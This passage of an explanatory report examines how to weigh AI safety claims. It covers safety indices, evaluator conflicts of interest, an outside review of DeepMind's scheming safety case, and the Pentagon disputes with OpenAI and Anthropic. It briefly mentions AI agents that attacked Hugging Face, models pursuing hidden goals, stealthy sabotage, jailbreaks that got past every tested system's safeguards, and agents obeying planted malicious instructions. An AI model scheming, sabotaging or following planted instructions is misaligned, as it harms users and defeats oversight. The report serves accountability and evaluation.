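| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that all of the top four companies had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds. This finding is more useful than the grades because readers can check it against the old policies.

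The institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on public information and had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. A company that lies convincingly could therefore score higher than one that admits its faults. Five companies also answered the institute's survey, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't.

The weights are also a matter of choice. Reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, while the six areas counted equally. Anthropic's published letter grades average about 2.55 with equal weights. If existential safety, its worst area, counted for half, the average would fall to about 2.05. The order of the top three would stay the same, so the ranking is less sensitive to the weights than the grades are.

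Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the graders, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises, but it is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would make up less than 2% of the total.

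The institute's views make its ranking of Anthropic more believable. Its index put Anthropic first, though its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is fair for indicators such as whether a developer stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a full safety framework, which developers of open models can do as easily as others.

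The scores also aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its section on safety frameworks, so a company that does badly in both may have been marked down twice for much the same reasons.

An overall score can also hide a change to the promise a reader cares about. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored 2.64. A year later, after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, it scored 2.66. The indicators had changed by then, and Anthropic had started publishing Risk Reports, so the withdrawal may well have lost it points that it gained elsewhere. Readers can look for the withdrawal in the grading sheets at the back of the index, which list the evidence for each company and indicator.

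## Finding out who tested the model, who paid and who could publish

Groups that score AI companies from published documents mostly have to assume that the documents are true. An outside evaluator with access to the model can check them, so a good outside test is some of the best evidence a reader can get. But the company usually decides which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has an interest in staying on good terms with the company. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and researchers have measured its effects.

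### What payment does to findings

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the articles' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was meant to test. Authors who had ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 articles that concluded passive smoking wasn't harmful.

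After allowing for an article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of concluding that passive smoking isn't harmful were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco industry ties. If an author without ties had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion, an author with ties who wrote a similar article would have a 91% chance. The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of its range, a factor of about 16, would raise 10% to 65%. The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. In either case, the industry's authors would probably have written the same thing if passive smoking were deadly, so the difference matters little to a reader.

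The effect in medicine is milder. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results and 50 had favourable conclusions, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 would have favourable conclusions.

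Standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A sponsor can run a careful study and still choose a question that suits its product. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which is a good reason to read an evaluator's results before its summary.

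The tobacco and medical figures use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. But reviewing a whole field leaves more room for judgement than counting how many patients recovered. Rating a model's overall risk as "low" is more like the tobacco reviews, and counting the hacking tasks it completed is more like a drug trial. Readers should therefore worry more about who paid for an overall risk rating than about who paid for a count of completed tasks.

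### The Gujarat experiment

These studies compared existing work, so they can't show what would happen if someone changed how evaluators are paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that directly in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

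The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

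The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
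- In the second year, they paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading was less likely to attract attention. The changes cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then polluted less, and the biggest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

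This change makes a clean report much stronger evidence. Suppose that 60% of readings really exceeded the limit and that auditors always reported clean readings correctly. Under the old system, auditors would have passed 29 of every 60 excessive readings, giving a clean report a likelihood ratio of about 2. Under the new system, they would have passed only 6 of every 60, for a ratio of 10. A clean report would raise the probability that a plant was within the limit from 40% to 58% under the old system, and to 87% under the new one.

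Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. An evaluator's general reputation is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the terms of a particular job.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

Disclosure is the most common response to a conflict of interest, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. Each guesser saw a jar briefly from a distance and got written advice from another student who had examined it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results for the 147 students.

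| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average size of guessers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.69 |

When the guessers knew about the conflict, advisers exaggerated by about $4 more. They may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or they may have inflated their advice because they expected guessers to discount it. The guessers did discount it somewhat more, but not enough.

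The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

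Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can build a reputation, when clients can punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but their objection applies well to AI. If a company calls its model's risk low and the model later causes harm, outsiders will find it hard to tell a biased judgement from an honest mistake.

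Disclosure helps readers more when they can act on it, such as by looking for another source, than when it only warns them to be sceptical. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone was trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference. Readers can reduce the influence of a company's figure for a model's risk by writing down their own rough estimate before looking at it.

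### Six questions to ask about an AI test

The research suggests six questions about any outside test of an AI model.

| Question | Answer that should lower a reader's confidence |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | The company, after sounding out several |
| Who paid, and did it cover the work? | The company, or a budget too small for the job |
| How long did the evaluator have? | A few days, for a question that needs months |
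| Which version did it test? | An early one, or one with different safeguards |
| Who could edit or block the report? | The company could remove findings as well as secrets |
| Does the evaluator need the company again? | Its future access or income depends on staying welcome |

Who tested the model, who paid and who could publish matter more for judging praise than for judging criticism. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften bad news, so any bad news it does publish is strong evidence.

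Readers can easily forget to check which version of a model outsiders tested. In 2023 a team then called ARC Evals, now METR, tested GPT-4 before release, but OpenAI reported that the team didn't have the final version. Readers should also check what the outsiders did. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, METR reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety experiments and made recommendations. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but it isn't the same as repeating the experiment.

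### METR

METR is unusually strict about who pays for its work. Donors provide most of its money, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, a rule that matters more now that Anthropic's listing has made many of those employees rich. METR also lists pooled funds among its supporters, and the rule would be harder to apply to a fund that took employees' money and decided for itself where to send it.

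AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", so it can run their models without paying. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and losing them would hurt all of that work. METR also gets money from the UK's AISI and the European AI Office, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with governments. Donors who worry about losing control of AI may also be more eager to fund an evaluator that keeps finding cause for concern.

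The companies have more influence over what METR can publish. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and METR says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. Approving evidence is different from approving conclusions, but if a company approves only the reassuring evidence, readers can't see how well the evidence supports a worrying conclusion. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment caused a similar problem.

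METR has also depended on the companies for access. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (May 2024) that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR hadn't meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. By October 2026, METR had a team working inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. A company can stop extending such invitations unless a law or contract prevents it.

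Outsiders can't see all of these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to unreleased models. Staff discuss the most sensitive models only by codename. Evaluators need some secrecy, because a company wouldn't show its unreleased models to one that leaked. Still, METR's independence would be easier to check if each report listed the free access METR had received and every change the company had requested.

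### Apollo Research

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo says it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, citing growing market demand for its research and evaluations. Apollo Research (2026) also announced a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

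These plans give Apollo opposing incentives. An evaluator that wants AI companies as customers has a reason not to embarrass them, but one that sells monitoring tools gains when people believe agents need monitoring. Apollo says it added governance mechanisms to keep to its mission, but readers should still ask who paid for each evaluation and whether the people who sell the products had any say in it.

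In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that companies should give embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, the same access as employees. It pointed out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would be an obvious supplier of embedded evaluators, so it stands to gain if companies agree. Its argument is still good, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released. Outside testers with deep access to OpenAI in 2026 also found gaps in its internal monitoring, which they could hardly have found by testing a finished product.

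### FrontierMath

A sponsor can weaken a test without editing the results. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

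Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and it admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Some of them hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them, but outsiders had to rely on that promise. A set of problems that OpenAI had never seen would have protected the test better, and Epoch was preparing one.

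In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had announced a different version in December and may have given it more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it is good evidence that a headline score may not describe the product people can use.

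FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but companies also advertise their results on safety benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed such benchmarks. One thought companies often publicise them "as a part of PR campaign". The interviewees who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on internal tests and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts are a reason to ask a company which tests it used when it decided to release a model.

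### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can avoid depending on a company by working from what it has published. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people from a governance taskforce, a London university and SaferAI spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

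DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act as secretly as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading.

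The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's losses don't reach the reviewers' threshold for severe financial harm, which was losses above $1 billion. Both examples weaken DeepMind's argument by showing that one bad change can get through ordinary oversight and do enormous damage. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could deliberately sabotage a company without anyone noticing.

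The reviewers also found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or said which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or written it only as research. These are useful findings, and a company would have had little chance to suppress them. But the reviewers relied on public documents, so they couldn't check whether DeepMind had unpublished answers. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, without which they would have had little to review.

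### RAND's statement of interests

Companies that are paid to test AI models also help write the advice on how much testing is needed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND and the testing company Irregular, sets out what governments and companies should do first to secure AI. Irregular sells model evaluations, security assessments and audits to leading AI companies and governments.

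The paper's unusually frank statement of interests discloses that several recommendations match services Irregular sells and could expand the market for them, and that two authors co-founded the company and own shares in it. It also discloses that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. Irregular could gain business from standards for top-level security testing, which the experts who took part ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and from audits of AI companies and systems, which they ranked seventh for importance.

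RAND gave the disclosure statement to peer reviewers before they read the paper. The reviewers had no financial interest in the recommendations, and RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a better use of disclosure than a note for the public, because the reviewers had the expertise to look for bias and could demand changes.

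The statement covers four of the twelve authors, including one who co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. It doesn't mention that another author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that could also gain if organisations spend more on AI security. Readers should compare even a good disclosure with the list of authors.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The first level is the best that current practice achieves. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage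 and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but say the top two aren't yet feasible.

The levels would make it harder for a company to use the word "audited" for both a week of testing and a deep investigation. They wouldn't stop an auditor with deep access and a reason to please the company from writing a misleading report, and the Gujarat experiment didn't test anything like these levels.

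The same paper proposes safeguards that are closer to what worked in Gujarat. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a think tank. He told Fortune that AVERI wasn't interested in conducting audits itself, which removes one obvious conflict (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). But his co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get more work if the proposals succeed.

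Pooled funding has the best experimental support of any remedy, but it was tested as part of a package. The researchers in Gujarat made their first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. Paying auditors from a pool would probably achieve much less if companies could still pick them, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would get more work. Donations already separate METR's income from the companies it assesses, but each company still decides whether to give METR access.

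Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of those may have conflicts of their own. Repeat checks look easier, because a company could store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without the first team knowing in advance which ones. This would work for measurable results, such as whether a model can complete a hacking task. It would be much less useful for checking a judgement that catastrophic risk is low, because no measurement can show whether that judgement is right, which also leaves no basis for an accuracy bonus.

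Evaluators also need the right to publish their results. Without it, as Stein-Perlman argued in 2024, outside tests don't make a company accountable to the public. A contract could let the company remove trade secrets and dangerous details, correct factual errors and add a reply, but not change the conclusions. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this remedy, because the auditors sent their reports to the regulator and the experiment didn't vary who could publish. The remedy hasn't been tested in AI either.

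A public register of evaluations would help too. Since 2005, medical journals have required researchers to register drug trials in advance, partly so that others can notice when results never appear. If AI evaluators registered each evaluation when it began, a company could still delay or block a report, but readers would know it was missing.

Embedded evaluators would solve some of the problems of time and access, since they could see how a company trains its models and recheck a problem after a fix. The main worry is that they could grow too close to the people they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment was more hopeful, as auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three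 days a year at each plant, so the experiment can't show how evaluators would behave after a year working alongside Anthropic's staff.

Rotating auditors regularly might help, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors there from filing false reports. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would be especially useful for embedded evaluators, who might otherwise be assessing people they hope will hire them.

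## Weighing what governments say when they are customers, testers and promoters

Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the AI companies they test, so they avoid the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution auditors unreliable. Governments also employ spies and cryptographers whose expertise no private evaluator can match. But the same government may be buying a company's models, counting on them for economic growth, or fighting the company in court. An official who praises or condemns an AI system may be speaking in any of these roles.

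| Role | How it can bend what officials say | How it can bend what the company says |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | They call the tools they bought safe and lawful | It makes the limits in its contract sound firmer than they are |
| Tester | They go easy on companies that could withdraw access | It treats having been tested as having passed |
| Regulator | They exaggerate the danger, or their control over it | It tells them whatever might soften the rules |
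| Promoter of national industry | They play down risks at home and stress those of foreign rivals | It presents its own interests as the nation's |
| Opponent | They describe a commercial quarrel as a threat | It describes the same quarrel as a matter of principle |

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, with AI for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. On surveillance and weapons, the company wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen".

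Both sides had reasons to say this. OpenAI wanted the contract without losing staff or customers who objected to it, and the department wanted to show that a responsible company could accept its terms. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the contract means. The wording is a better guide, but OpenAI has published only excerpts, including two clauses it added on 2 March after criticism.

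| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | Anything legal that no other clause forbids |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Autonomous weapons wherever no rule requires human control |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring with some constraint, or of data the department doesn't consider private |
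| Added 2 March: not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans | Collecting Americans' data while targeting foreigners |
| Added 2 March: no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, even with purchased data | Whatever the department doesn't count as any of the three |

The weapons clause has the biggest gap, because it doesn't forbid anything that the rules on autonomous weapons allow. It still has some effect, since OpenAI could terminate its contract if the department broke those rules.

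The main rule is a January 2023 directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person has to approve each strike.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen the limits. The excerpts only partly support this. They give a date for the directive, but not for "law, regulation, or Department policy." The years in the names of the surveillance laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, are part of their titles, and Congress has amended that act many times. If another clause ties the contract to today's rules, OpenAI could settle the question by publishing it.

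Critics focused on surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought Americans' smartphone location data in bulk and didn't think it needed a warrant. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. She later conceded that OpenAI couldn't protect against an agency buying commercial data.

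The March clauses were an improvement because they mention purchased data, but The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". American spy agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and they call this collection incidental. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. He said no, then added "not wittingly", but leaked documents soon showed that the NSA did collect such data.

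OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA wouldn't use its services without a new agreement. That promise doesn't appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted.

Some of these critics had interests too. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. One of its sources, Brad Carson, co-founded Public First, which Anthropic partly funds. Another, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. These interests don't change what the word "deliberate" means, and anyone can check the critics' reading against the clauses.

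OpenAI's best defence rests on how it deploys its models, not on the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working with the department. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't allow. This physical limit is useful because a drone that relies on a distant data centre stops working once an enemy jams its signal. It is less useful against a system that picks targets in the cloud and sends them to a weapon. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully use its filters to block a use that the contract permits. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, said the answer depended on language nobody had made public.

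Anthropic's earlier arrangement flatly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. So OpenAI may be right that its limits are easier to enforce, while its critics are right that the limits are narrower. Since the amendments, OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance is fairly well supported, except for incidental collection. Its claim about autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on where the models run.

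### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The department had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it did not. That label is for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems.

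Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a good model for checking a government's warning, because Lin compared the danger officials described with what they did at the time. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael had called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Lin found that this didn't fit the officials' conduct:

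- When Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. That would have meant Claude was essential to national security.
- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- The department had accepted the same two limits for two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.
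- In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The government's technical case also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it, and by 24 March Michael was describing only the risk from future versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. The main remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

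Michael also had a conflict of interest. He wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, and a finding that Anthropic was dangerous would pressure the company to give in. The department's regulations assigned the assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But a month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation required no bad motive. It considered the risk real, even if the company's intentions were "noble", because Anthropic shapes Claude's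 behaviour in training and the department will need new versions.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's argument that Anthropic had spoken out about safety for years without punishment, and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Lin had better evidence than timing. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government's lawyers had also argued that a company like Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, in which case signing wouldn't have removed the danger.

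Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or planned to. The term "supply-chain risk" doesn't mean that officials found a fault in the product. The label that still stands in Washington shows that the law lets the Pentagon avoid a supplier that sets conditions.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it doesn't justify forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic. The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

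Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion. One partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. If the government's measures stood, the company expected to lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic had a reason to estimate these losses high, since it was asking the court for protection from them.

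Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and the company could present itself as the one that had said no. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic couldn't have suffered much, because its valuation had risen. Lin replied that her order of 26 March had blocked the measures before they could do their full damage.

Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the losses it expected when it refused, not the losses it later suffered. On 26 February it had heard Hegseth's threat and had no court order to protect it. A company that treated its limits as publicity could have accepted softer wording and still advertised them. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits, but much weaker evidence about its other promises. Anthropic also wasn't opposed to military work in general, since its terms already allowed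 offensive cyber operations.

One of the reasons Amodei gave the Pentagon was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Companies seldom criticize their own product to a customer who is asking for more.

The dispute makes other companies' statements about the Pentagon harder to interpret. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that now praises the department's terms may be sincere or may fear the same designation. OpenAI's public opposition to Anthropic's designation deserves more weight, because the designation hurt OpenAI's closest rival and criticising it could have annoyed a new customer.

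### The government's own testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. No British law requires companies to provide access, so AISI negotiates it. Taxpayers fund AISI, which began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024.

AISI is better protected from influence by companies than by ministers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment and get AI into public services. In February 2025 the department changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, and in the same announcement disclosed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Its agreement with OpenAI that July covered government use of OpenAI's technology and the sharing of technical information with AISI.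 There is no public evidence that a minister has changed a test result, but a department that wants deals with these companies has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

The institute also recruits from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Such hiring gives the institute unusual expertise, but it also raises the same worry about friendly relations with the companies that applies to private evaluators.

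AISI shares its results with developers and publishes some of them. It has said that it isn't a regulator and doesn't declare models safe, so a company that mentions AISI testing has shown only that the test took place. Some of the published results are unfavorable, such as the 2025 finding, cited by Transformer, that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. But that finding doesn't embarrass any particular company, so results for a named model, such as those AISI has published for Claude Mythos Preview, are a better test of its independence.

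The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He told it to test American and foreign systems, look for security flaws and foreign influence in the foreign ones, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The department also runs a programme to export American AI.

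CAISI's access to American models has also depended on voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in August 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the public learned of them only afterward, from OpenAI.

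CAISI has treated Chinese models differently. On 30 September 2025 it published a long comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported that when testers used a common trick to get past the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely, on average, as the American models to follow malicious instructions that a third party had planted. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

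Eric Hartford, who builds open models, called the report a political hit piece and noted that it had no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors. He has an interest in defending open models, and his point about backdoors doesn't contradict the findings on malicious requests. The stronger objection is that CAISI chose the comparisons, and Lutnick's conclusions went well beyond them. A model that is easy to misuse can still be a sensible choice for a company that adds its own safeguards.

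Still, these reports are unusually easy to check. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. CAISI has also given a Chinese developer some credit, calling Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI's measurements generally deserve more trust than the Commerce Department's press releases about them, but it is also worth asking whether CAISI publishes equally detailed results when an American model does badly.

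### When officials dismiss the risks

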